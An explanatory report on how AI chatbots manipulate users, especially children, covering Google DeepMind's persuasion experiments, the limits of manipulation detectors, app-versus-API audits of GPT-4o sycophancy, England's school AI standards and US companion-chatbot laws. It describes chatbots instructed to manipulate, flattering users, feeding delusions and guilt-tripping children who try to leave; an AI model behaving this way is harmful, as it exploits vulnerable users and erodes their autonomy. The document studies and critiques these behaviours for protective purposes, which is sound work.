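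KORA has also audited 11 apps. A simulated child aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17 talks to each app, and auditors separately run 22 checks on its store listing, sign-up process, account settings and screens. These checks matter because an app whose character says goodbye politely may still use daily rewards to bring a child back. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use* warns that each score is a snapshot, and that a low score indicates risk but does not prove harm to a child.

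### Google DeepMind's experiments on adults

Tests with simulated users cannot show whether manipulation works on people. The largest attempt to find out is a set of nine Google DeepMind studies by Akbulut and colleagues, published in March 2026, which used Gemini 3 Pro and involved 10,101 adults in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, they rated a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or compared two invented food supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

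- **Cards.** Participants read a set of cards that favoured one side.
- **Hidden goal.** They exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had instructions to win them over to one side without inventing facts or deceiving them.
- **Hidden goal and manipulation.** The model had the same kind of goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, for example, and could put some of their bonus payment towards a charity, an investment or a supplement.

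A language model searched the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of messages from the chatbot instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of messages from the chatbot given a goal but no such instruction.

The table shows what share of the participants who initially disagreed with the cards or the model switched sides, and what share of all participants committed some of their bonus. The percentages are calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

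| | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective in finance, where both versions changed significantly more minds than the cards and persuaded more people to invest. In public policy, both versions changed more minds and gained more petition signatures, but the difference in donations wasn't statistically significant. In health, only the version instructed to manipulate did better than the cards, and it had no significant effect on what people did.

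Some of the variation between subjects may come from the cards. The cards in the health studies looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to outperform them.

In public policy, the chatbot instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other chatbot, but it was not significantly better at changing what people believed or did. In health, the same instructions raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%. The number of cues is therefore a poor guide to their effect. A chatbot can also score high on efficacy without manipulating anyone, because the measure includes people who changed their minds for good reasons.

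Individual cues also gave mixed results. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news. But the model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting, in which case the appeal did not cause the resistance.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) includes a task in which a person plans a trip with a chatbot over 15 turns. The chatbot tries a dark pattern at five points fixed in advance, and the person makes a decision straight after each attempt. The fixed schedule prevents the chatbot from using dark patterns only on people who resist, and the researchers can match each attempt to the decision that followed. They also check that the chatbot followed the script, since a model may depart from it.

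Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between British and American participants showed no significant difference. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were more likely to commit to some action, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. These comparisons combine all three groups, including people who only read cards, so they may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus rather than how easily a chatbot manipulates them.

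### Facts as a means of persuasion

Experiments on political persuasion help explain why extra manipulation added so little. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of factual information in a model's messages affected persuasion more than the model's size or whether it tailored its arguments to the person. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots in the United States, Canada and Poland persuaded voters mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

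Persuasion through factual claims is reassuring only if the claims are true. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A chatbot that changes someone's mind with an invented statistic has deceived her, even though she was responding to what looked like a reason. A detector that checks only for appeals to guilt and urgency would miss this deception.

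The topics in these experiments are also well suited to factual arguments. There is plenty of evidence to cite about a tax or an investment fund, but an AI companion could cite very little to persuade a teenager to stay up another twenty minutes. Emotional pressure may matter more in such cases, as the farewell experiments suggest.

### Why most of a detector's flags can be wrong

Nobody can read millions of messages, so both researchers and companies rely on automated judges. Even an accurate one can mislead when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 2% of a tutor's messages are manipulative, and that a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In 10,000 messages:

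- 200 are manipulative, and the detector flags 180 of them.
- 9,800 are not, and the detector flags 490 of them.

Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, or about 27%. Anyone who treated the share of messages flagged as the rate of manipulation would report 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

About 95% of the same detector's flags would be right in a laboratory test where half of the messages were manipulative. A supplier that advertises such a figure needs to say how common manipulation was in the test.

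The assumptions are fairly realistic. On examples that experts considered clear, Akbulut and colleagues' judge detected 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of its flags were correct. If these figures and its overall accuracy of 94.8% pool all the examples, it wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the messages that contained no cues. It may wrongly flag fewer messages in ordinary conversation. In simulated dialogues where the model was just helping someone decide, it flagged only 1.9% of messages, and some of those flags may have been correct.

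Borderline messages are much harder to classify. On a set chosen for difficulty, the judge's accuracy against ordinary people's opinions fell to 57.3%. Experts who labelled a small sample of these messages agreed only slightly with the judge, and no better than chance with the ordinary people. A better model won't solve this, because there is no agreed answer for it to learn.

General-purpose models have similar difficulties. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif and Rosales Laguan, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 as detectors of manipulative text. The models scored between 65.2% and 89.7%, and were consistently weak at spotting text that undermines a person's autonomy. These models are old, but the distinction between text that undermines autonomy and text that doesn't is subtle even for people.

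A second detector reduces false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first, examined only the flagged messages and made independent mistakes, about 87% of the messages flagged by both would be manipulative. Two language models often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, and a person should still review the messages that matter most. These checks are especially important where schools have to monitor AI tools. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages would raise at least one false alarm for 92% of pupils who received 50 such messages, and teachers would soon stop checking the alerts.

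### Examining products in use

Most benchmarks test a model through its API, the programming interface that software developers use, and not through the apps that children use. In those apps, the company may have added a system prompt, safety filters and memory.

Test results can differ greatly between a chatbot's app and its API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT app, accessed through ordinary paid accounts, with the API version that OpenAI provides for researchers. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grand delusions or pseudoscience, and research assistants copied its messages into the app by hand. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns and graded every reply for behaviours such as flattery, escalation and referring the user to help.

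GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred users to help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, behaving somewhat worse in the app. No simple correction would therefore convert an API score into a score for the product. When the researchers retested the same API model within two months, its behaviour had reversed, so an audit result means very little without a date.

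The grading has limits, since the two assistants' scores for each behaviour had a correlation of only 0.41. Kirgis and colleagues also used ChatGPT's temporary mode so that one conversation couldn't affect the next, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out the effects of memory.

Other kinds of evidence fill some of these gaps.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How the product treats a user of a given age who behaves in a given way | The user isn't real, and a new account has no history |
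| Real conversations | What children and chatbots actually write to each other | The children who share conversations may be unusual, and the messages are private |
| Usage logs | What users do next, such as stay, leave or pay | Usually only the company has them |
| Internal documents | What staff knew, wanted and rewarded | They may be incomplete, and don't measure the effect on users |

Test accounts are the easiest method for outsiders to use, and they work well for comparisons. An auditor can open an adult's account and a child's account that differ only in stated age, send both the same messages, and see whether the product treats the child's account differently.

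Real conversations are better than scripted ones for measuring how common a manipulative behaviour is, as long as the sample is reasonably representative. Transcripts collected only from families who have complained would show that a problem exists but greatly exaggerate how often it happens. Real conversations also contain things that no researcher would think to script.

Usage logs can connect a message with what the user did next. If pupils stay four minutes longer after an AI tutor's plea to stay than after a plain goodbye, the plea may be working, but the tutor may also plead more often with pupils who were already enjoying themselves. A company can find out whether the plea works by showing the two messages to users at random, as many already do to choose button colours. Outsiders can rarely run such tests. As Kirgis and colleagues observe, independent researchers have to take companies'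 published analyses of their own users at face value.

Internal documents are the best evidence of a company's intention. A plan to "increase session length with emotional goodbyes" would leave little doubt. More often, the documents might show that staff noticed the chatbot's pleas for users to stay, saw that usage was up and did not remove them. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update was valuable because no test of the model could have revealed how the company decided to release it.

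### When no single message looks manipulative

A rate that sounds low can still affect many children. If 2% of messages are manipulative, a child who receives 50 messages has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one manipulative message, because the chance that none is manipulative is 0.98^50, or about 36%. For 100 messages, the chance of seeing at least one is 87%.

This assumes that the messages are independent, which they probably aren't. Pleas cluster around goodbyes, and some characters produce many more of them than others. A 2% rate works out at one manipulative message per child on average, but that average would be the same if every child got exactly one or if 2% of the children got only manipulative messages and the rest got none. Anyone trying to protect children needs to know which of these extremes is closer to the truth, which the overall percentage doesn't show.

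A deeper problem with counting messages is that each one may be harmless on its own. Suppose an AI tutor asks, "Want to try one more?" Any teacher might say that, and a good detector would let it pass. But if the tutor asks this after 2% of ordinary answers and after 90% of messages in which a pupil says she wants to stop, the timing shows what the wording does not, that the tutor has learned or was designed to make leaving difficult.

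A companion app can do something similar over several weeks. On Monday it tells a girl that it loves hearing about her day. On Thursday it remarks that her friend Maya has seemed busy lately, and the following week it says it is glad she can always talk to it. A parent who read only one of these messages would see nothing wrong, but together the messages could lead the girl to think less of her friends and more of the app.

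To find manipulation that depends on timing, an auditor has to compare a chatbot's messages with the moments at which they appear, for example by checking whether it becomes warmer when a user tries to leave or mentions upgrades more often when the user is upset. The auditor also needs to keep the messages in order, because totals can hide when things happened. In Kirgis and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often in the app, but at different points in the conversation. A referral in the second message is less useful if the chatbot encourages the user's delusion in the next 18.

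Following one child for weeks means storing much of what she writes, including things she would tell nobody else. A company could reduce the intrusion by keeping only counts, such as how often its chatbot argues when a user says goodbye, and deleting the text. Counts can reveal the tutor's timing, but they would probably miss the remarks about Maya.

### Experiments on children

Nearly all experiments on whether manipulation works have used adults, for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm is indefensible even when the participants are adults, so they used invented charities, funds and supplements, and afterwards explained the deception in a video and a compulsory quiz. A six-year-old might not understand such an explanation, or might keep worrying about a robot that had seemed sad. Parents can consent for their child, but they can't know beforehand how attached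 the child will get.

The harms that worry parents most, such as dependence on an AI companion, develop slowly. No ethics committee should let researchers give children a companion designed to make them dependent and then track for a year how many lose their friends. Short experiments are easier to justify, but they end too soon to measure dependence.

Experiments that remove manipulation are more acceptable than experiments that add it. If an AI tutor already sends pleading messages to pupils who want to leave, a researcher could remove those messages for a randomly chosen half of the pupils, then compare how long the two groups stay and how much they learn. No pupil would face more manipulation than they do now. But only the company can make this change, and it may not like the results.

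Researchers can also follow children who use these products by choice. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, calls for studies that track children as they grow up, to find out whether emotional dependency persists, deepens or goes away. Researchers would still find it hard to separate a chatbot's effects on children from the reasons they turned to it. They could at least record how each child was doing before she started using a companion, which nobody can reconstruct after a year of use.

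## Standards for AI used in schools

Schools have to decide which AI tools pupils may use long before a year-long study of dependence could be finished. In England, they can work from the Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, updated on 19 January 2026, which explicitly ban manipulation and give examples such as flattery and advertisements mixed into teaching.

### Who the standards address

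The standards are mainly for companies that develop educational software or supply it to schools and colleges. They would apply to a general-purpose chatbot that a school offers its pupils, but not to a companion app that a pupil uses at home. The company dealing with the school is responsible for meeting them, even if another company built the underlying model.

The standards are guidance on what the Department "expects" and carry no penalties. Most of the older sections, such as those on filtering and privacy, also list laws that a product may help a school or supplier obey, but the four sections added in 2026 (on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation) do not. If a school finds an AI tutor pleading with pupils, it can complain to the supplier and stop using the tutor, but the standards give it no other remedy.

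Public purchasing gives the standards some force. The Department for Education's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* invites bids to develop tutors that schools could use from 2027, and makes meeting the standards a condition.

The first version, from January 2025, described outcomes and left the methods to suppliers. In *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Phillipson said the Department developed it with companies including Google and Microsoft. The Department then consulted more than a thousand young people. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies credits those discussions with many of the 2026 additions, including the pupils' idea of a "schools mode" that helps them work out an answer instead of supplying it. His organisation, Connected by Data, published the report on the discussions, so he is not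 a neutral judge of their influence.

Suppliers who help write a standard may favour rules they already meet. But the 2026 version includes compulsory time limits and a near-ban on cartoon characters, which few companies would have requested.

### What the manipulation section bans

The Department bans "manipulative or persuasive strategies" and gives seven examples:

1. Sycophancy and flattery, such as "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!"
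2. Deceiving or misleading the user.
3. Absolute or unjustified confidence.
4. Pressure to conform, such as "Your peers have already completed this task".
5. Provoking negative emotions, such as guilt or fear, to motivate the user.
6. Threatening harm, loss, punishment or the withholding of benefits if the user doesn't do something.
7. Inappropriate promises of reward. A completion badge is acceptable because it is transparent, low-stakes and has an educational purpose. Rewards must not relate to personal worth, social status, academic achievement or anything outside the learning task.

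It also bans exploiting users, with four examples:

- designing interactions to prolong use for engagement or revenue
- steering users towards paid options through biased wording or layouts
- blending teaching with advertisements or promotional content
- using dark patterns to trick users into actions they didn't intend.

Neither list is exhaustive. The ban on blending would clearly cover an explanation of fractions that promotes an app halfway through, but it may not cover a labelled advertisement in a separate box below the explanation.

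The manipulation section applies to tools for teachers as well as pupils, so a lesson-planning tool shouldn't call a weak plan brilliant. The sections on emotional and cognitive development apply only to products for learners.

### Limits on personality, answers and time

The Department expects products not to imply emotions, consciousness or personhood, because an AI tutor can't easily plead loneliness if nothing about it suggests that it has feelings. Products should avoid "I think", as well as names and avatars that suggest a person, except in short role-plays with an educational purpose. An AI could play a Spanish waiter in a lesson that clearly marked where the scene began and ended, but a reading app hosted throughout by a talking badger would probably not meet the standard.

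Phillipson defended this strictness by saying that humanlike AI can encourage unhealthy trust and disclosure in children. The experiment with the robot Robovie partly supports this concern, although it didn't test small features such as the word "I". People use "I think" to admit doubt, so simply deleting it would make the tutor sound more certain, which could breach the rule on unjustified confidence. The tutor could express doubt without using "I" by saying, "This answer may be wrong, so check it by drawing the fractions."

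Products should also have default time limits. They should suggest breaks and, at a hard limit, end the session until a teacher or administrator resets it. This would stop a pupil halfway through a difficult problem as well as one the tutor had pressured to stay, but teachers can override the limit if they record a reason.

A more precise rule forbids products from changing how they respond when a learner tries to leave. It would cover an AI tutor that asks "Want to try one more?" mainly when learners say goodbye.

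AI tutors can also please pupils by doing their work for them, and the cognitive development section addresses this. A tutor should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers when pupils let it do their thinking, for example by pasting in an answer or clicking straight through to the solution.

### An audit of a maths tutor

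Suppose a company sells schools a maths tutor for 11-year-olds, hosted by a cartoon hedgehog called Pip. To meet the standards, the developer would have to change most of what makes Pip memorable.

| What Pip does now | What the developer would change | Evidence a school could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I think you're a genius!" after most answers | Comment on the pupil's working, without "I" or empty praise | Replies to test pupils who insist on wrong answers |
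| Shows the full solution on request | Give a hint first, and the solution after a genuine attempt | Logs of what pupils did before each solution appeared |
| Sounds equally sure of every answer | Check calculations, and point out answers that need checking | Error rates for confidently worded answers, by topic |
| Announces how many classmates have finished | Show the teacher's deadline instead | A list of all prewritten messages and notifications |
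| Warns that a streak is ending and promises a place in the top set | Offer a completion badge with no countdown | The rules that trigger each reward and reminder |
| Looks sad when a pupil leaves | Save her work, say goodbye and add time limits | Several hundred replies to goodbyes, and any trials of different wordings |
| Shows a bright "Get Plus" button beside the hints | Remove it from pupils' accounts | Screenshots of every screen a pupil can reach |
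| Remembers her pets and friends | Keep only what teaching or required monitoring needs | A sample of the stored data, and the privacy risk assessment |

The developer would also have to remove Pip's name and face, or limit them to short role-plays. The Department doesn't make an exception for popular characters, though the company might object that children like Pip. They probably do, and some may practise only because of Pip.

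A policy document promising that Pip never pressures pupils would be poor evidence that it doesn't. A teacher could test Pip by logging in as a pupil and saying goodbye ten times, but if Pip responded to one goodbye in ten with a plea to stay, the teacher would still have a 35% chance of seeing no pleas (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

A supplier can run far more tests. If 300 goodbyes produced no plea to stay, the true rate would probably be below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no pleas in 300 tests only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the test goodbyes resemble what pupils write, since "can i go now its dinner" might get a different response from "I would like to end this session."

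The school should also ask which version the supplier tested and when, because a chatbot's behaviour can change within weeks. The Department expects suppliers to test new versions before release, so they should have records of these tests.

### Teaching also involves persuasion

Taken literally, a ban on "persuasive strategies" would rule out much teaching, including telling a pupil to practise fractions because they make up half the test. The standards themselves require some persuasion, since products should encourage breaks, suggest asking a teacher or classmate, and direct distressed pupils to human help.

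The examples narrow the ban considerably, because most describe plainly unfair tactics and lawyers often interpret a general word in light of the examples beside it. Phillipson's speech also supports a narrow reading. She said the aim was to restrict "persuasive or exploitative design", then explained that children shouldn't be on apps or screens for longer than their education requires.

But several of the examples are too broad. A tutor that says "Try the first step and then you can see the solution" is withholding a benefit until the pupil does something, yet the cognitive development section asks for this. A badge for finishing ten questions is acceptable, but a badge for getting nine of them right appears to breach the rule because it rewards academic achievement. An honest warning that a pupil is falling behind could also be covered, since it may worry her and is meant to motivate her.

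Some items also depend on the designer's purpose. Prolonging use is exploitation if the company does it "for increased engagement or revenue", but extra questions that prolong use could also help a pupil learn. A school will rarely see the internal documents that would show why the company added them.

The wide wording is defensible because it stops a company from escaping the ban by arguing that a new trick is persuasion rather than manipulation, a distinction philosophers disagree about. But a cautious developer might remove honest reasons along with the guilt trips, leaving a tutor that can't explain to a pupil why practice matters.

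The examples are clear enough for a supplier acting in good faith, but not for an inspector who has to pass or fail a product. One added sentence would fix most of this: "Products may encourage learners with accurate, relevant reasons that they can understand." The Department seems to recognise that the text needs interpretation, because the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* (2026) describes a joint project with the Department to collect imagined products that comply with the standards, breach them or raise questions about what they mean.

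### The Children's Code and other guidance

The UK Information Commissioner's Children's Code, a statutory code that came into force in 2020, covers online services that under-18s are likely to use. It says these services should not nudge children into giving unnecessary personal data or weakening their privacy settings, for example by making the "yes" button much larger than the "no". The code encourages nudges towards privacy and wellbeing.

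The rule on nudging is also narrower than the Department's ban. It wouldn't cover Pip's sad face, which doesn't prompt a child to give any data. The Code's section on harmful uses of children's data comes closer to covering it. That section recommends presenting the choice to continue neutrally, without suggesting that a child will lose out by stopping. But the Code is part of data protection law, so it might not apply if Pip used the same prewritten plea with everyone.

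The Code has legal weight because the Commissioner takes it into account when enforcing data protection law, and can fine companies that break that law. Its application to schools is complicated because the Commissioner's guidance distinguishes suppliers that decide how to use pupils' data from those that only follow a school's instructions. The Department expects any product that processes personal data to comply with the Code, which may extend it to suppliers it would not otherwise cover.

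The IEEE, an international engineering association, takes a different approach in its voluntary standard on age-appropriate digital services, IEEE 2089-2021. The standard sets out a process in which a company works out whether children use its service, assesses the risks to them and records what it did in response. Pip's developer would have to consider how the sad face might affect children, but the standard doesn't list forbidden expressions. A company can use this process to find problems that no list anticipates, but it can also follow the process carefully and still make a bad decision.

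UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, is broader still and is not binding. In it, UNICEF asks governments and companies to protect children's safety, privacy, development and wellbeing. Australia's 2023 national framework for generative AI in schools also relies on general principles and mainly addresses schools and education authorities. Both give good reasons to object to Pip's plea, but the English list would settle an argument with Pip's developer more quickly.

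The English approach also differs from some American state laws on companion chatbots, which exempt educational tools.

### Monitoring pupils' feelings

To enforce some of these protections, schools would have to monitor pupils closely. The Department expects products for learners to log pupils' messages and the AI's replies, record how long each pupil uses the product, and report each pupil's level of "personal and emotional engagement" to teachers without revealing the content. The products should also alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, to disclosures that suggest danger or emotional dependence. The listed signs of distress include surges in night-time use and repeated refusal to end a session.

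The case for some monitoring is strong. If a pupil tells an AI tutor that someone at home is hurting her, she needs an adult to know, and keeping this secret would protect her privacy but leave her less safe.

But pupils may also tell a chatbot things they aren't ready to tell a teacher, and may stop if they learn that it reports on them. Hiding the monitoring to prevent this would breach the Children's Code, which requires services to make it clear to children when they are being monitored. Misleading pupils about it would also breach the manipulation section.

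The Department sensibly says that suppliers should store only the minimum information needed, restrict access to authorised staff and use it for no other purpose. The most useful safeguard may be the rule that an AI tutor shouldn't invite personal or emotional disclosures, since a tutor that discusses only maths will collect less personal information. But storing the minimum is hard to reconcile with logging every prompt and reply.

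Reports on every learner's engagement are the hardest part to justify because they include pupils who show no sign of being at risk. A teacher who sees that a girl's emotional engagement is "high" can't tell whether she is being bullied or mourning a pet. It would be better to send serious concerns to the safeguarding lead with the relevant messages, and produce no emotional reports on other pupils. The school might then miss a pupil who is slowly becoming dependent on the AI tutor, though records of how long she uses it would give some warning.

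These reports also describe the pupil's behaviour and not the tutor's. The Department lists "reluctance to end sessions" as a worrying pattern, but Pip's sad face could be causing that reluctance. The standards would be better if they also required a count of how often the tutor pleads with pupils to stay when they say goodbye.

### Who checks suppliers' claims

Some suppliers already say they comply. Teachmate (2026), whose AI platform for teachers has more than 380,000 users, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer helped the Department develop the standards, so they should understand them, but the table is still the company's assessment of its own product.

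Writing for Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of lesson materials, Urquhart (2026) says in *Choosing AI for your school* that Oak's lesson assistant, Aila, exceeds the standards and isn't designed to flatter teachers. This is plausible for a neutral, task-focused tool, but Urquhart offers no test results. Aila and Teachmate's platform are for teachers, so their makers don't have to meet the sections on emotional and cognitive development. Their claims are therefore little evidence of whether a tutor for children could comply. In January, Davies suspected that many tools that schools were using or considering would not yet meet the new standards.

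Independent audits suggest that schools should be sceptical of suppliers' paperwork. The EDDS Institute told Parliament's Education Committee that it had audited ten widely used educational platforms between September and December 2025. It reported that suppliers typically relied on policies and other documents to show compliance, rather than on controls that auditors could verify. Several could not produce basics such as a completed privacy risk assessment.

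These audits predate the manipulation section and didn't test for manipulation. The institute didn't name the products, which makes its findings harder to check, and as an auditor it has an interest in recommending more audits. Even so, a supplier that can't produce a fairly routine privacy assessment is unlikely to have tested how its product responds to hundreds of users' goodbyes.

For now, schools are responsible for most of the checking. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* offers them 13 questions to ask about an AI tool, though the company supplies tutoring. The questions help only if a school can verify the answers. The UK Safer Internet Centre accredits filtering systems, but Powell notes in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that its scheme doesn't cover monitoring. Even a good filter wouldn't stop an AI tutor from making a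 pupil feel guilty.

The government has moved slowly towards doing the checks itself. During debates on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, it rejected calls for clear standards for classroom technology and would only "consider consulting" on certification, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. It opened that consultation in November 2026. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the Department would run the scheme and might legally require companies to join if too few volunteered. The proposals cover AI tutors and would require designs that "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

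A certificate would spare thousands of schools from repeating the same checks, but if the Department's inspectors mainly read policies, they could certify Pip without trying to leave a lesson. They need to test each product as pupils would use it, and test it again whenever the model changes.

The Department may also have a conflict of interest, because it is commissioning AI tutors while planning to judge whether they are safe. Phillipson has said AI could be the biggest boost for education in 500 years. Publishing the test conversations along with the certificates would let parents and researchers check the Department's judgement.

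## American laws on companion chatbots

American state laws on chatbots mainly cover the companions children use at home, unlike England's school standards. Several states now prohibit companies from letting their chatbots use certain techniques on children, such as pretending to be lonely when a child says goodbye.

A law that names specific techniques avoids the argument over what counts as manipulation. Nobody has to prove that a chatbot's plea was hidden or that it bypassed the user's reasoning, only that it is the kind of message the law describes. But a company can switch to a technique the legislators didn't think of.

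### Washington's eight techniques

The clearest example is the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), usually called HB 2225. It passed the House 74 to 21 and the Senate 43 to 5, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law defines an AI companion chatbot as a system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, humanlike responses, and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. This definition depends on what the software can do rather than how the company sells it. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that it may therefore include tutors and assistants. ChatGPT could well qualify because it can remember earlier conversations.

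Four kinds of product are exempt, including business tools such as customer-service bots, video game characters that can't discuss unrelated topics, and voice-controlled speakers. A speaker loses its exemption if it sustains relationships or produces emotional responses, and a business tool loses its exemption if it does both. A talking toy like Miko, which acts frightened when a child leaves, would probably not qualify for the speaker exemption.

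The fourth exemption is for "narrowly tailored educational tools". The tool must operate in a school or instructional setting, exist solely to support specific learning objectives from a curriculum, and offer no open-ended companionship. An earlier version of the Washington bill had a much broader exclusion for chatbots used specifically for education. Under the final wording, a tutor that discusses only fractions is probably exempt, but Pip, the cartoon hedgehog that remembers a pupil's pets and friends, may not be.

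The rules on manipulation apply if the chatbot is "directed to minors" or if its operator (whoever makes it available or controls access to it) knows that a user is under 18. The operator must then take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". The law describes these as techniques that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user, and it lists eight of them.

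| Technique | A message it would probably cover | A harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | "Come and talk to me whenever you're lonely." | An invitation to return for a spelling test |
| Excessive praise designed to build attachment or prolong use | "Nobody I talk to is as special as you. Stay a bit longer?" | Warm praise for a good essay |
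| Mimicking a romantic partner or building a romantic bond | "Goodnight, my love." | Romeo's lines in a drama exercise |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to stop, cut down or delete the account | "I'll be so sad if you leave me now." | The same plea before she mentions leaving |
| Promoting isolation, exclusive reliance on the chatbot for support, or similar dependence | "I'll never leave you out like they do." | A remark that her friend has seemed busy lately |
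| Encouraging a minor to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults | "Let's keep this between us." | Advice to a girl who is afraid of her father |
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often | "You don't need a break yet." | "Want to try one more?" |
| Soliciting gifts or spending framed as necessary to keep the relationship | "Upgrade, or we can't be together." | "A scarf would cheer me up." |

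The item on secrets could backfire. A girl whose father hits her may be safer telling a teacher first, and a chatbot that advised this would be encouraging her to withhold something from a parent. A court would probably not punish that advice, but a nervous company might stop its chatbot from giving it.

Three of the items (on praise, isolation and breaks) refer to what a message or statement is "designed" to do. This raises the problem of intention again, because a chatbot may have learned to praise users excessively in training without anyone designing it to. The item on goodbyes is better drafted, because an auditor can compare the user's message with the reply without knowing why the chatbot wrote it.

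The list also leaves out curiosity hooks, although one of them kept adults talking longest in the farewell experiments. That message, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", expresses no distress and doesn't mention breaks. The word "including" before the list means that other techniques can count, but a lawyer would still have to argue that a curiosity hook prolongs an emotional *relationship* and not just a conversation.

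### Reasonable measures, hourly notices and lawsuits

A duty to take "reasonable measures" requires a company to try to prevent violations. If a company tests its chatbot on several thousand goodbyes, corrects any pleas for the user to stay, and checks again after each update, it probably hasn't broken the law if it misses one. A company has a much weaker defence if it never tests, or if its system prompt includes the line "make the user feel needed", even if the chatbot rarely follows it.

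Operators must also tell every user that the chatbot is artificial at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. The chatbot must not claim to be human. The operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and must publish how many crisis referrals it made the previous year.

A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, injured people can ask for a court order and their actual damages, which a judge may increase up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 cap. But the Act allows private claims only for injury to "business or property". Parents could try to recover the cost of a subscription their daughter bought to keep her companion, but her distress alone would not support a claim. The state attorney general can also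 sue under the Act, which is likely to matter more when the harm is purely emotional.

### "I enjoyed our talk, come back tomorrow"

Suppose a companion chatbot knows that a user is thirteen and ends a conversation with this sentence. Is that legal in Washington?

The first half is probably allowed. "I enjoyed our talk" claims a feeling the chatbot is unlikely to have, but the item on simulated feelings covers only unpleasant ones expressed in response to the user's wish to leave. The chatbot also hasn't claimed to be human.

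"Come back tomorrow" is harder to classify because its purpose depends on the conversation. If the girl has spent the evening describing how she eats lunch alone, the chatbot is inviting her to return for emotional support or companionship, which is the first technique on the list. After twenty minutes of Spanish verbs, it is inviting her to practise. The item on frequent returns adds little here, because one invitation doesn't suggest that she *needs* to come back.

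How often the sentence appears also matters. If it appeared once in a thousand conversations despite careful testing, the company could argue that its measures were reasonable. If the company sent it as a notification every evening, it could hardly blame the model. The sentence is therefore probably lawful after the Spanish lesson but probably unlawful as a nightly message to a lonely girl. That seems right, but an inspector would need to see the rest of the conversation to tell the two cases apart.

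The law is also limited because a chatbot can avoid an explicit invitation by saying "I'll be here tomorrow" instead of "come back tomorrow", and a lonely girl would probably understand both the same way.

### Oregon, California and Connecticut

Oregon's SB 1546 also starts on 1 January 2027, but it covers fewer products. Gluck explains that the software must be designed to simulate a sustained relationship in all three of these ways: remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Software that operates solely for education is exempt. A general-purpose chatbot that never asks about feelings unprompted might be covered by Washington's law but not Oregon's.

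Oregon's ban on pleas is wider in one respect for children. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from answering a goodbye with simulated distress or "otherwise" trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent variable rewards, which are unpredictable prizes or compliments that reinforce a habit. A message such as "I enjoyed our talk, come back tomorrow" would probably be lawful, since it offers no reward and doesn't appeal for sympathy.

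California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, restricts manipulation the least of the three state laws. It requires chatbots to remind children every three hours that the chatbot is artificial and that they should take a break, and it requires safeguards on suicide and sexual content. It does not prohibit chatbots from pleading with a child who wants to leave. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) therefore warned companies that complying with California's law would not be enough in Washington or Oregon.

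| | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 | California SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleas when a child leaves | Restricted | Restricted | Not addressed |
| When the child rules apply | The operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | The operator knows or has reason to believe | The operator knows |
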